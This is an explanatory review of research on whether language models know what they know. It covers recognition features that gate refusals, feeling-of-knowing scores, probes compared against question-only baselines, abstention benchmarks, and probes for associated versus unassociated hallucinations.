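A feature measured at a subject's name can only reflect recognition of the subject, because a transformer can't use the text after the name when computing the feature. The feature must have the same value at the name in "Barack Obama's birthplace" and "Barack Obama's shoe size", although a model is much more likely to know the birthplace.

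In the chat model Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature at the end of the question that may be a more specific signal. In ordinary text, the feature was active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. On questions the model attempted, the feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. Some of that separation could still come from recognising the subject, since the comparison covered many subjects, both familiar and unfamiliar.

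### How recognition suppresses a refusal

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, declining to answer appears to be the default. Researchers traced the mechanism in 2025 using attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to the model's next word. The main steps are:

1. A question in the format of a conversation with an assistant activates "can't answer" features, which push the model to begin with an apology.
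2. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model recognises the name, "known answer" features suppress both of these groups, and the model answers.

The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same question about Michael Batkin, it responded that it had no record of such a person. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

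The same mechanism can fail when the model recognises a person but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. The guess was plausible because Karpathy is known for work on deep learning. The "known answer" features were active on Karpathy's name, though more weakly than on Jordan's. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher, the model declined without any intervention. Activating the "known answer" features made it invent one.

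In the Karpathy case, recognition suppressed the refusal and a learned association supplied the answer. A user would see the same kind of fluent reply as for a fact the model had stored.

The Gemma and Claude results support each other, since they come from different models and somewhat different methods, but they don't agree completely. Strengthening the "unknown" feature was enough to make Gemma decline, whereas activating the "unfamiliar name" features didn't make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The interventions in Claude also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a forum post about Llama 3.1 8B, reports that the model represents a question's answerability separately from its own tendency to abstain, so it can represent a question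 as unanswerable and still answer it.

### Confidence in answers that are always wrong

Refusals are only indirect evidence of what a model would say about its own knowledge. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, measured this more directly by asking models whether they could answer a question correctly before they answered it. Their score compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

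$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

One of their tests resembles Koriat's misleading questions. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer 5,000 trivia questions sixteen times each and kept the 1,149 that it got wrong every time. They then compared its score with how often it repeated its most common wrong answer. (They had already trained this model to judge its own knowledge, using a method described below.)

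| Share of attempts giving the most common wrong answer | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 840 | 0.413 |
| 20–40% | 178 | 0.486 |
| 40–60% | 71 | 0.571 |
| 60–80% | 29 | 0.591 |
| Over 80% | 31 | 0.808 |

An accurate judge would give all these questions a score near 0. The model's average score was about 0.45, and it was most confident when it kept repeating the same error.

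The relationship is fairly weak, though, with a rank correlation of 0.24, and the highest average comes from only 31 questions. The answer key may be wrong or incomplete for some of those questions, since an answer that a model gives at least 13 times out of 16 is sometimes correct.

Fu and colleagues also placed short texts before 1,460 questions, after removing any text that contained the right answer.

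| Text before the question | Average score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 43.6% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.677 | 51.0% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | 39.7% |

Incorrect sentences about the subject raised the score more than correct ones, even though accuracy fell slightly. This fits Koriat's theory that relevant material increases the feeling of knowing whether or not it is right. But the largest effect was the drop after unrelated words, which the theory doesn't obviously predict. The model may have treated the words as a source it was supposed to answer from.

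Unfamiliar text can also disturb a model's judgements about plain facts. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, had 21 open models read 100 statements about things that don't exist and then judge true statements. The models generally withdrew more correct judgements when the things were newly invented, such as a city called Norminsk, than when they came from well-known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom.

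Adding relevant material to the prompt can also improve the judgement. On 440 mathematics problems, the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.60 with the question alone to 0.91 when the prompt included the model's full solution. With the solution included, the model could assess its own attempt, which is much more specific to the problem than the question's general appearance.

### How learning new facts affects the judgement

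If a model learns the answer to a question, its judgement of whether it can answer should change too. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B on trivia answers. Accuracy rose in all seven models, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but the AUROC of the models' judgements fell in six. In Qwen2.5-3B it fell from 0.739 to 0.519, which is close to chance. The other five drops were between 0.016 and 0.042, and two of those models had already been near chance.

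The errors went in both directions. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer, the share it judged it couldn't rose by 19 percentage points. Of the questions that the 32-billion-parameter model got wrong, the share it judged it could answer rose by 11 points.

The problem also appeared when the researchers inserted 200 facts by editing a model's weights directly instead of using ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64.0%, while the judgement's AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553. This may be because the judgement relies on cues that the training didn't update. Learning one fact about an obscure person might not make the name much more familiar to the model.

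Fine-tuning can also damage what the model already knows. In the main experiment, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions raised accuracy on those questions from 68.0% to 87.4%, but lowered it from 67.2% to 54.6% on 1,000 others. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a similar loss, in which accuracy on known facts left out of the training peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training contained only facts the model already knew. A judgement can therefore become outdated either because the model has gained an answer or because it has lost one.

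### Training the judgement to follow the model's knowledge

Fu and colleagues developed a three-stage training method that stores changes to the model's knowledge and changes to its judgement in separate sets of added weights.

1. The model answers each training question 32 times. If an answer is wrong, the researchers replace only the wrong words, for example changing "Charlotte Brontë" to "Jane Austen" as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. They train on the answer itself, ignoring the surrounding text, and save several copies of the model as it learns.
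2. They train the judgement on all these copies. The target is whether a particular copy answers the question correctly, so the same question can have the target "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one.
3. They use reinforcement learning to train the model to reason briefly, judge whether it can answer, and then either answer or explain why it can't. For a question it can answer, a correct answer earns 2 points and declining costs 1. For a question it can't answer, a wrong answer costs 2 points and a valid explanation earns 0.5.

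The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 questions left out of the training.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC of the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.688 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 0.519 |
| Stage 1 | 67.9% | 0.603 |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 69.9% | 0.770 |
| All three stages | 69.2% | 0.809 |

The more careful first stage protected the model's accuracy but still made its judgement worse than before training. Most of the recovery came from the second stage. Four runs of the first two stages averaged an AUROC of 0.777, so that result is fairly stable. The figure for ordinary fine-tuning probably exaggerates the damage, because three further runs with slightly different settings averaged 0.627.

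EliCal, an existing method for training models to judge their answers, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model, although it lowered accuracy to 62.2%. The advantage of the three-stage method is therefore that the judgement remains good after the model has learned new facts, not that it is better than was already possible. A lightly trained version of EliCal applied after the first stage reached an AUROC of only 0.618.

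The improvement partly transferred to other question sets. Without further training, the AUROC was 0.810 on SelfAware (0.768 for the original model), 0.733 on Natural Questions (0.665) and 0.644 on WebQuestions (0.597). These gains are about a third to a little over half of the gain on the trivia questions. Running the whole method on Natural Questions, with a different set of test questions, raised the AUROC only from 0.629 to 0.647. In Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, simpler training of the judgement lowered the AUROC from 0.520 and 0.525, respectively, to 0.500.

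The judgement also needs retraining as the model continues to learn. Over three rounds of new facts, the AUROC of a judgement trained only in the first round fell from 0.798 to 0.754. Among questions the model got wrong, the share it judged it could answer rose from 45.5% to 75.2%. Retraining in each round kept the AUROC near 0.80. If the judgement only checked whether an answer was stored, like Koriat's computer directory, we would expect it to keep up with the new facts without retraining. But the unchanged judgement kept most of its ability to separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, so it wasn't tied entirely to what the model knew in the first round.

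### Whether the judgement relies on cues

The tests of consistency and added text used only the trained version of Qwen2.5-7B. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that, without a matched control, they can't tell whether training made the model's judgement sensitive to cues or whether it already was.

There is good reason to suspect that training contributed. The second stage teaches the model to predict whether its answer will be correct, and consistent answers are usually more likely to be correct, so the model could learn to give a high score whenever one answer strongly dominates. This summary knowledge would be useful on ordinary questions but would fail on questions the researchers selected because every answer was wrong. Repeating the test on the original model would show how much of the effect existed before training.

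The link with consistency is also only a correlation. A familiar name in the question might make the answers more consistent and separately raise the score. The added texts provide causal evidence, because only the text before the question changed. They show that related material can raise the trained model's confidence without improving its answers, but they don't show that a strong association stored in the model does the same.

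The location of the judgement is consistent with a cue-based process but doesn't establish one. Fu and colleagues disrupted the subject's name in Qwen2.5 models and restored the activations one layer at a time. The yes-or-no judgement recovered most strongly about two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas earlier work found the strongest signal for factual recall about one-third of the way through. The judgement could therefore depend on whatever recall has produced by that point, whether or not it is correct.

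The most direct evidence that recognition influences an explicit judgement comes from Ferrando and colleagues, who asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a particular player, film, city or song. The model leaned towards "yes" even for subjects it didn't know, and strengthening the "known" feature pushed it slightly further that way. Strengthening the "unknown" feature on subjects it did know moved it towards "no".

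## Knowledge of the question and knowledge of oneself

An error detector can do well using only the question's topic. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 science questions correctly and 20 of 100 history questions. A detector based only on topic assigns 80% confidence to every science question and 20% to every history question. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.80. But it can't separate the history questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, so its AUROC on history questions alone would be 0.5.

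A question's topic is question-side information, which anyone can identify from the question without using the model. A probe may also rely on the topic, because the model's activations at the end of the question represent both the topic and whatever the model has recalled.

### Subtracting what the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's success comes from the question:

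1. LLaMA-3-8B answers a set of factual questions, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They train a probe, here a small three-layer network, to predict the mark from LLaMA's activations just before it begins to answer.
3. They put the same questions through Sentence-BERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters that turns each question into a vector reflecting its meaning. A second classifier of the same design learns to predict LLaMA's marks from these vectors.
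4. They subtract the encoder's score from the probe's. The difference is their estimate of what the probe learns from the model itself.

The encoder has no access to LLaMA's activations and is probably too small to have stored many of the answers. It can still represent simple properties such as topic and format, so Seo and colleagues treat its score as the share that comes from the question alone.

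On ParaRel, a set of factual questions on 31 topics, the encoder alone reached an AUROC of 82.6 (on a scale from 0 to 100) and the probe reached 88.8, which leaves only about 6 points to attribute to the model. Chance is 50, so the encoder matched 84% of the probe's gain over chance (32.6 of 38.8 points). When the researchers trained on 15 of the topics and tested on the other 16, the encoder fell to 57.6 and the probe to 70.3, which widened the gap to about 13 points.

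| Questions | Encoder | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 82.6 | 88.8 | 6.2 |
| ParaRel, topics kept apart | 57.6 | 70.3 | 12.8 |
| Mintaka | 66.7 | 77.1 | 10.4 |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or numerical questions | 64.1 | 75.7 | 11.6 |
| Mintaka, the same with topics kept apart | 61.6 | 72.8 | 11.2 |
| HotpotQA | 68.4 or 70.1 | 80.6 | 12.2 or 10.4 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 55.4 | 73.2 | 17.8 |

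Seo and colleagues give two values for the encoder on the full HotpotQA set. The gap between the probe and the encoder in the last row depends heavily on the measure. With comparison questions removed, the probe beat the encoder by 17.8 points of AUROC but only 0.3 points of accuracy (76.3% against 76.0%). LLaMA got 71% of these questions wrong, so a classifier can be fairly accurate by predicting failure most of the time.

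### Where the shortcuts come from

Topic is the main shortcut in ParaRel, because LLaMA's success rate was close to 0 or 1 on many topics. Format matters more in Mintaka, where LLaMA answered 72.8% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and 40.1% of the numerical ones. This gap is unsurprising, since random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right.

Other shortcuts come from faults in the answer key. The ParaRel dataset lists "physics" as the field of Daniel Bernoulli, who also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that answers "mathematics" is right but is scored as wrong. If this happens often, a detector can learn to predict failure whenever a question is about someone's field of work. Similarly, the SimpleQuestions dataset includes a question about the name of a TV action show, for which the only accepted answer is *Genji Tsushin Agedama*. A detector that learns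 to expect errors on such questions has learned about the answer key, and its predictions would get worse if the key were corrected.

Seo and colleagues also tried using the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the answer as a confidence score, which leaves less room for topic information. They told LLaMA to answer in one word because ordinary answers often begin by repeating the subject, which takes no knowledge. This score reached only 69.2 on the full ParaRel set, far below the probe, but 73.1 with topics kept apart, slightly above the probe's 70.3.

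### Whether the subtraction works

The method assumes that the two contributions add up:

$$A(\text{question and model}) \approx A(\text{question}) + A(\text{model})$$

where $A$ is the AUROC. This can't be literally true, because two useless sources would score 50 each and 100 together. The difference makes more sense as the amount that the model's internal state adds once the question's information is available. Even then it can miss real self-knowledge. Suppose a model knew every science fact in a test and no history, and a probe detected only whether the model had retrieved an answer. The probe would score 100, but so would an encoder that detected the subject, and the difference would be 0.

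Scores also can't exceed 100, so the encoder's 82.6 on the full ParaRel set leaves only 17.4 points to gain, and the probe gains 35% of them. With topics kept apart, the probe gains 30% of the remaining 42.4 points. The share is between 29% and 40% in every row of the table. Seo and colleagues interpret the larger differences between the probe and the encoder on the refined sets as greater use of information about the model. But when they separated the ParaRel topics, the probe's score fell by 18 points, and the difference grew because the encoder's score fell by 25.

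The subtraction can also overestimate the model's self-knowledge. LLaMA is several hundred times the size of the encoder and probably represents the question in more detail. For example, it may be much better at distinguishing well-known people from obscure ones. A person's popularity helps to predict accuracy, but it is question-side information, since anyone could look it up. The subtraction removes whatever part of this information the encoder captures, and the rest is mistaken for self-knowledge.

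A stronger baseline suggests this is a serious problem. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) replaced the small encoder with an embedding model of 8 billion parameters and with other language models. They might, for example, train a probe on Gemma's activations to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe on its own activations beat the best probe on another language model by 0.2 points on Mintaka and lost to it by 1.2 points on HotpotQA. Its advantage over the embedding model was also small. The experiments differ in several ways, including the version of Llama, but Seo and colleagues had found differences of 10 points or more on these datasets. Much of what their subtraction attributes to the model therefore seems to be available to any capable model that reads the same question.

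Some evidence points the other way. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used trivia questions to train linear probes on the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted the models' success on other factual question sets better than both the models' stated confidence and methods without access to the activations.

### Knowing one's weak subjects

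Calling the encoder's score "question-side" is slightly misleading, because its classifier was trained on whether LLaMA's answers were correct. The classifier learned which kinds of question LLaMA tends to get right, so it would be wrong most of the time for a model with the opposite strengths.

"I am weak in history" can therefore be true self-knowledge, but it only summarizes how well the speaker knows the subject. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that knows little history but does know about Abraham Lincoln. A person in that position could notice that they knew about Lincoln, whereas a detector based on topic would reject the Lincoln answer along with every other history answer.

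This limits the detector in practice. If a user of the model with 80% accuracy on 100 science questions and 20% on 100 history questions accepts only answers with at least 50% confidence, the topic detector discards the 20 correct history answers and lets through the 20 wrong science answers. Accuracy still rises from 50% across all answers to 80% among the accepted ones, so the detector is useful, but it would need information about the individual question to do better.

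Summary self-knowledge can also be more detailed than a list of subjects. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes XConf, a method that keeps a record of a model's past tasks, the confidence it stated and whether it succeeded. For a new task, XConf finds the 50 past cases most similar in both task and stated confidence, and calculates the model's success rate on them. The model then reads some of these cases and revises its confidence, and XConf averages the revised confidence with the success rate. Without stated confidence in the search, the AUROC of the success rate fell from 0.822 to 0.741 on average over six sets of reasoning, coding and image questions. This suggests that the model's stated confidence adds information about the present task beyond how it usually does on similar ones.

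### Benchmarks of unanswerable questions

Several benchmarks use questions that nobody can answer to test whether a model recognizes its limits. SelfAware, one of the best known, has 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones. According to *Abstain-R1* (2026), three annotators had to agree that a question was unanswerable before it was included. The reasons a question might be unanswerable include a lack of scientific consensus and complete subjectivity.

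Seo and colleagues object that recognising unanswerable questions requires reading comprehension but no self-knowledge. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable for a model with 1 billion parameters, a model with 70 billion or a person. The label depends only on the question, so a classifier could learn it without any information about the model. The skill is still useful, since a model should detect when a question has no answer, but a high score doesn't show that the model can recognise gaps in its own knowledge.

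The same problem affects *AbstentionBench* (2025), a larger collection that includes problems with a missing premise. Some of its labels do depend on the model, since it counts some questions as unanswerable because the answer changed after the models' training data ended. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to say "I don't know" when it can't solve a problem. If that model declined a very hard but solvable mathematics problem, *AbstentionBench* would count this as a mistake, because it doesn't separate flawed questions from sound ones that are too hard for the model.

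Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tried to separate the two reasons for declining to answer. In their benchmark, a model can answer a question, label it as flawed, or label it as sound but beyond the model's ability. They scored each kind of refusal with F1, which is high only if the model flags most of the right cases and few of the wrong ones. On factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for recognising flawed questions and 29.0 for recognising its own limits, while Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 and 4.0. The gap was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4 (74.2 and 67.4), and on mathematics problems several models were better at recognising their own limits.

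Reasoning at length sometimes lowered a model's score for recognising its own limits. Two versions of Qwen3-235B were about equally accurate on mathematics (80.0% for the one that reasons before answering, 78.9% for the one that doesn't), but the reasoning version scored 0 for recognising its own limits and the other scored 84.8. Ren and colleagues suggest that such models learn to expect that a solution exists and attribute a failure to find one to the question.

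Even this benchmark doesn't fully test whether a model knows which questions it can answer. The score for recognising limits uses only flawed questions and questions the model failed to answer. A model that said it couldn't answer any of the sound questions would get a perfect score and an accuracy of 0. The two numbers therefore have to be read together, and neither measures how well the model separates the sound questions it can answer from those it can't.

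### Holding difficulty constant

Another way to remove question-side information is to compare only questions of equal difficulty. Researchers often define difficulty by how many models fail a question, as *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) does. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to check whether XConf merely detects hard questions. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5 397B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on nine benchmarks, which ranged from exam questions to tasks for agents. For each model, they sorted the questions into four levels by how many of the other three models had solved them. They then calculated the AUROC using only pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same level.

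| Confidence score | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, difficulty held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.765 | 0.736 |
| Success rate on similar past cases | 0.834 | 0.778 |
| XConf | 0.844 | 0.788 |

Stated confidence lost surprisingly little on average, so most of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones did not come from difficulty that all the models share. Its score fell from 0.845 to 0.746 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but did not fall on MMLU-Pro. XConf lost more, as one would expect of a method that looks up similar tasks.

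However, four levels measure difficulty only coarsely. Questions that all three other models solved can still range from trivial to moderately hard, and confidence could follow that difference. The control also doesn't account for weaknesses specific to one model. If Claude were worse than the others at a certain type of problem, lower confidence on all problems of that type would raise its AUROC, although this would again be summary self-knowledge. The models also stated their confidence after working on the task, so they had much more information than LLaMA had before it began to answer.

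The strictest test compares a right and a wrong attempt by the same model at the same question, so topic, popularity and difficulty are identical. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. Across different questions, adding the activations to a baseline of token probabilities and question features raised AUROC by about 0.05. Within questions, a probe separated right from wrong attempts with an AUROC of 0.740, though on only 73 pairs. In a second set of 237 pairs, the final answer came later in the correct attempt 78% of the time, and the probe's signal followed this timing. The probe may therefore have detected how far the attempt had progressed, which is neither a property of the question nor knowledge of the answer.

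### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model does

If a model has information about itself that outsiders lack, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same record of that behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict simple properties of its own answers, such as the second character of its reply to a given prompt, without first writing the reply. They then trained GPT-4o on the same data about Llama's answers.

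On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior better than Llama did, with 49.4% accuracy against 36.6%. More training examples didn't close the gap. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may partly compute its reply internally and then read off the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed on long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer under pressure from the user. It was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

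Later results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' behaviour was easier to predict from their own explanations than from explanations by models from other families. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), however, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and each predicted the other as accurately as itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict what they would do from a record of their own past behaviour. Their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.19 on average, compared with 0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 made the predictions from the same record.

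Similarity alone could also explain a self-prediction advantage. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses work which found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves. Every model is most similar to itself, and that work found no further advantage after controlling for similarity.

Predicting whether one's answer will be correct is harder than predicting its second character. Simulating its reply perfectly would let a model predict that it will say "Chicago", but not that Chicago is wrong. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prediction on MMLU exam questions. Before seeing any answer, Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special information about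 their own correctness. But Llama answered about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been about as accurate. We therefore can't learn much about either model from these two figures.

Ashuach and colleagues offer a better test of correctness. They noticed that pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A probe on Gemma can therefore predict Llama's success by predicting Gemma's own. To remove this advantage, they trained the probes on all the questions but evaluated them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

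On these questions, a model's own activations did have an advantage. Averaged over layers, it was 1.5 to 3.4 points of AUROC on TriviaQA and 1.5 to 2.5 points on HotpotQA for the three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and emerged about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, which is consistent with a signal that builds up as the model recalls a fact. There was no advantage on mathematics problems, perhaps because their difficulty depends more on their structure than on what a particular model has memorised.

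The size of these gaps implies that the models' own probes had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the TriviaQA questions where models disagreed. The scores are low partly because the probes had learned to use shared difficulty, which doesn't help when exactly one of the two models is right. A probe trained to ignore shared difficulty might do better, but with training only on the disagreements, a probe on the other model could succeed by reversing its prediction.

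## Whether probes can separate recalled facts from associations

When a model guesses about someone absent from its training data, a probe can detect the guess fairly easily, because the model retrieves little about that person. The "Chicago" answer is harder to detect, because the model has learned a great deal about Obama and retrieves some of it, but not his birthplace. Two groups have looked inside models for a difference between recalled facts and learned associations, and their results seem to conflict. One found that heuristics and recalled facts leave different traces in the network, while the other found that errors driven by associations look almost the same as correct answers.

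### Four ways to complete a sentence

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored her birthplace, or it may have gone by her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built sets of examples that keep such cases apart. They distinguish four prediction scenarios:

- **Ordinary text:** the model continues a sentence that doesn't call for a fact.
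- **Guesswork:** the model gives an answer of the right kind, such as a city, but without confidence.
- **Heuristic recall:** the model answers confidently from a partial cue, such as a surname.
- **Exact recall:** the model retrieves the stored fact.

The researchers sort the predictions using three tests. First, they check that the prompt asks for a fact and that the prediction is of the right type. Second, they count a prediction as confident only if it is among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt. Finally, they look for surface cues that could explain the answer. For example, they ask the model in which country a name is common, and they replace the name with "He" or "She" to see whether the wording of the prompt already favours the answer.

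The last test shows only that a heuristic was available, not that the model used it. Saynova and colleagues therefore used invented people for their heuristic examples, since a model can't have stored a fact about someone who doesn't exist. GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) gave Japan as the citizenship of the invented Hirashima Hideyoshi, based on the name. It gave Canada for Balo Windhair because the wording of the prompt favours Canada whoever the subject is. For exact recall, the researchers used only confident, correct predictions about real subjects with a fair number of Wikipedia page views, and excluded any where they found a surface cue.

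To compare the scenarios, the researchers used causal tracing. They add noise to the subject's name, which usually lowers the probability of the model's answer, then restore one internal vector at a time and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

Suppose "Sweden" has a probability of 0.6, noise lowers it to 0.1, and restoring one vector raises it to 0.4. Restoring the vector recovers 0.3 of the 0.5 that was lost, an effect of 0.6, so that vector carries much of the information needed to predict "Sweden".

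For exact recall, causal tracing showed the largest effects in the MLP blocks of the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where the standard account of factual recall places the stored facts. For guesses and ordinary text, the late layers at the last position of the prompt mattered more. Heuristic predictions had no clear peak in causal tracing. When a second analysis translated intermediate vectors into words, the answers for these predictions emerged from the MLP blocks at the last position. Causal tracing gave similar results for Llama 2 7B and 13B.

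Blocking attention also separated the scenarios in GPT-2 XL. When the last position couldn't attend to the subject, the answer's probability fell by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for ordinary text. It hardly changed for heuristic predictions. This is a little puzzling for predictions based on names, since the name must reach the end of the prompt. It may travel through the tokens in between, or through layers outside the nine that the researchers blocked at a time.

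The comparison has a serious confound, though, because every heuristic example used an invented subject and every example of exact recall used a real one that was probably in the model's training data. The different traces might therefore reflect whether the subject was familiar from training rather than whether the model retrieved the particular fact. If the model used a misleading association to answer a question about a familiar person, its trace could still look like recall.

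### Associated and unassociated errors

In a paper that first appeared in October 2025, Cheang and colleagues studied language models' errors about real people. They asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth in 12,293 prompts. LLaMA answered 3,506 of them correctly.

To classify the errors, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the distributions before and after blocking, $P$ and $Q$, with the average of the two, $M$:

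$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad \text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if the distributions before and after blocking have no token in common. If there were only two possible tokens and blocking changed their probabilities from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80%, the divergence would be about 0.28.

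The threshold was the average divergence for correct answers. A wrong answer with a divergence above it counts as an associated hallucination, since the answer depends heavily on the subject, and any other wrong answer counts as an unassociated hallucination. LLaMA produced 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, and Mistral's figures were similar.

Associated errors were rare for obscure people. In the lowest third of the popularity scale, measured by Wikipedia page views, 1% of LLaMA's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the highest third, the shares were 14% and 34%. A user who asks mostly about famous people would therefore see far more associated errors than the overall count suggests.

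Cheang and colleagues then tested how well five detectors could separate each kind of error from correct answers. They trained the probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested each detector on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROC.

| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
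| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Agreement among five sampled answers did no better, with an AUROC of 0.62 on both models' associated errors and 0.84 on their unassociated ones. Token probability and popularity were useless for associated errors, as we would expect if a strong association makes a wrong answer about a famous person as probable as a right one.

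The same difference appeared when LLaMA was trained to refuse. The model refused 82% of new unassociated errors after training on errors of that kind, but only 33% of new associated errors after training on associated ones.

The model trained on unassociated errors refused 28% of associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had originally answered correctly, so its training had not helped it tell the two groups apart.

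### The argument that internal states show recall and not truth

From these results, Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, and that they reveal little about whether the output is true. A strict version of the argument would be:

1. Associated errors come from the same recall process as correct answers.
2. Probes detect whether that process took place.
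3. Therefore, probes can't distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

The best LLaMA probe had an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72. This is better than chance, so the strict conclusion that probes cannot detect these errors at all is false. Whether the probe detects them well enough to be useful remains an open question.

At a middle threshold, the detector that Cheang and colleagues examined caught 60.1% of associated errors and correctly passed 67.9% of right answers. If a perfect filter had already removed all of LLaMA's unassociated errors, 3,506 right answers and 1,406 wrong ones would remain, an error rate of 29%. With those detection rates, the detector would lower the error rate to about 19% by removing about 845 of the wrong answers, but it would also remove about 1,125 of the right ones, nearly a third.

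The weaker conclusion that probes are much worse at catching associated errors than other errors fits the data well. How far it extends beyond this experiment depends on the two premises.

### Do associated errors use the recall process?

Cheang and colleagues labelled errors as associated when blocking attention to the subject changed the output a lot, so the labelling rule guarantees one part of their evidence, that attention from the subject matters for these errors. They acknowledge this and offer separate evidence. Disrupting the vectors at the subject or at the last position had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers, and smaller effects on unassociated errors. The vectors at the subject were about equally large for associated errors and correct answers, and up to about 5% smaller for unassociated errors in LLaMA's middle layers.

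The rule also sorts errors into two groups, although their dependence on the subject presumably varies continuously. An error just below the threshold counts as unassociated, even though it depends on the subject almost as much as the average correct answer does. A large shift shows that the subject's name matters but doesn't show why. The model might have learned facts about the person, or the subject's name might make certain names for the father more likely.

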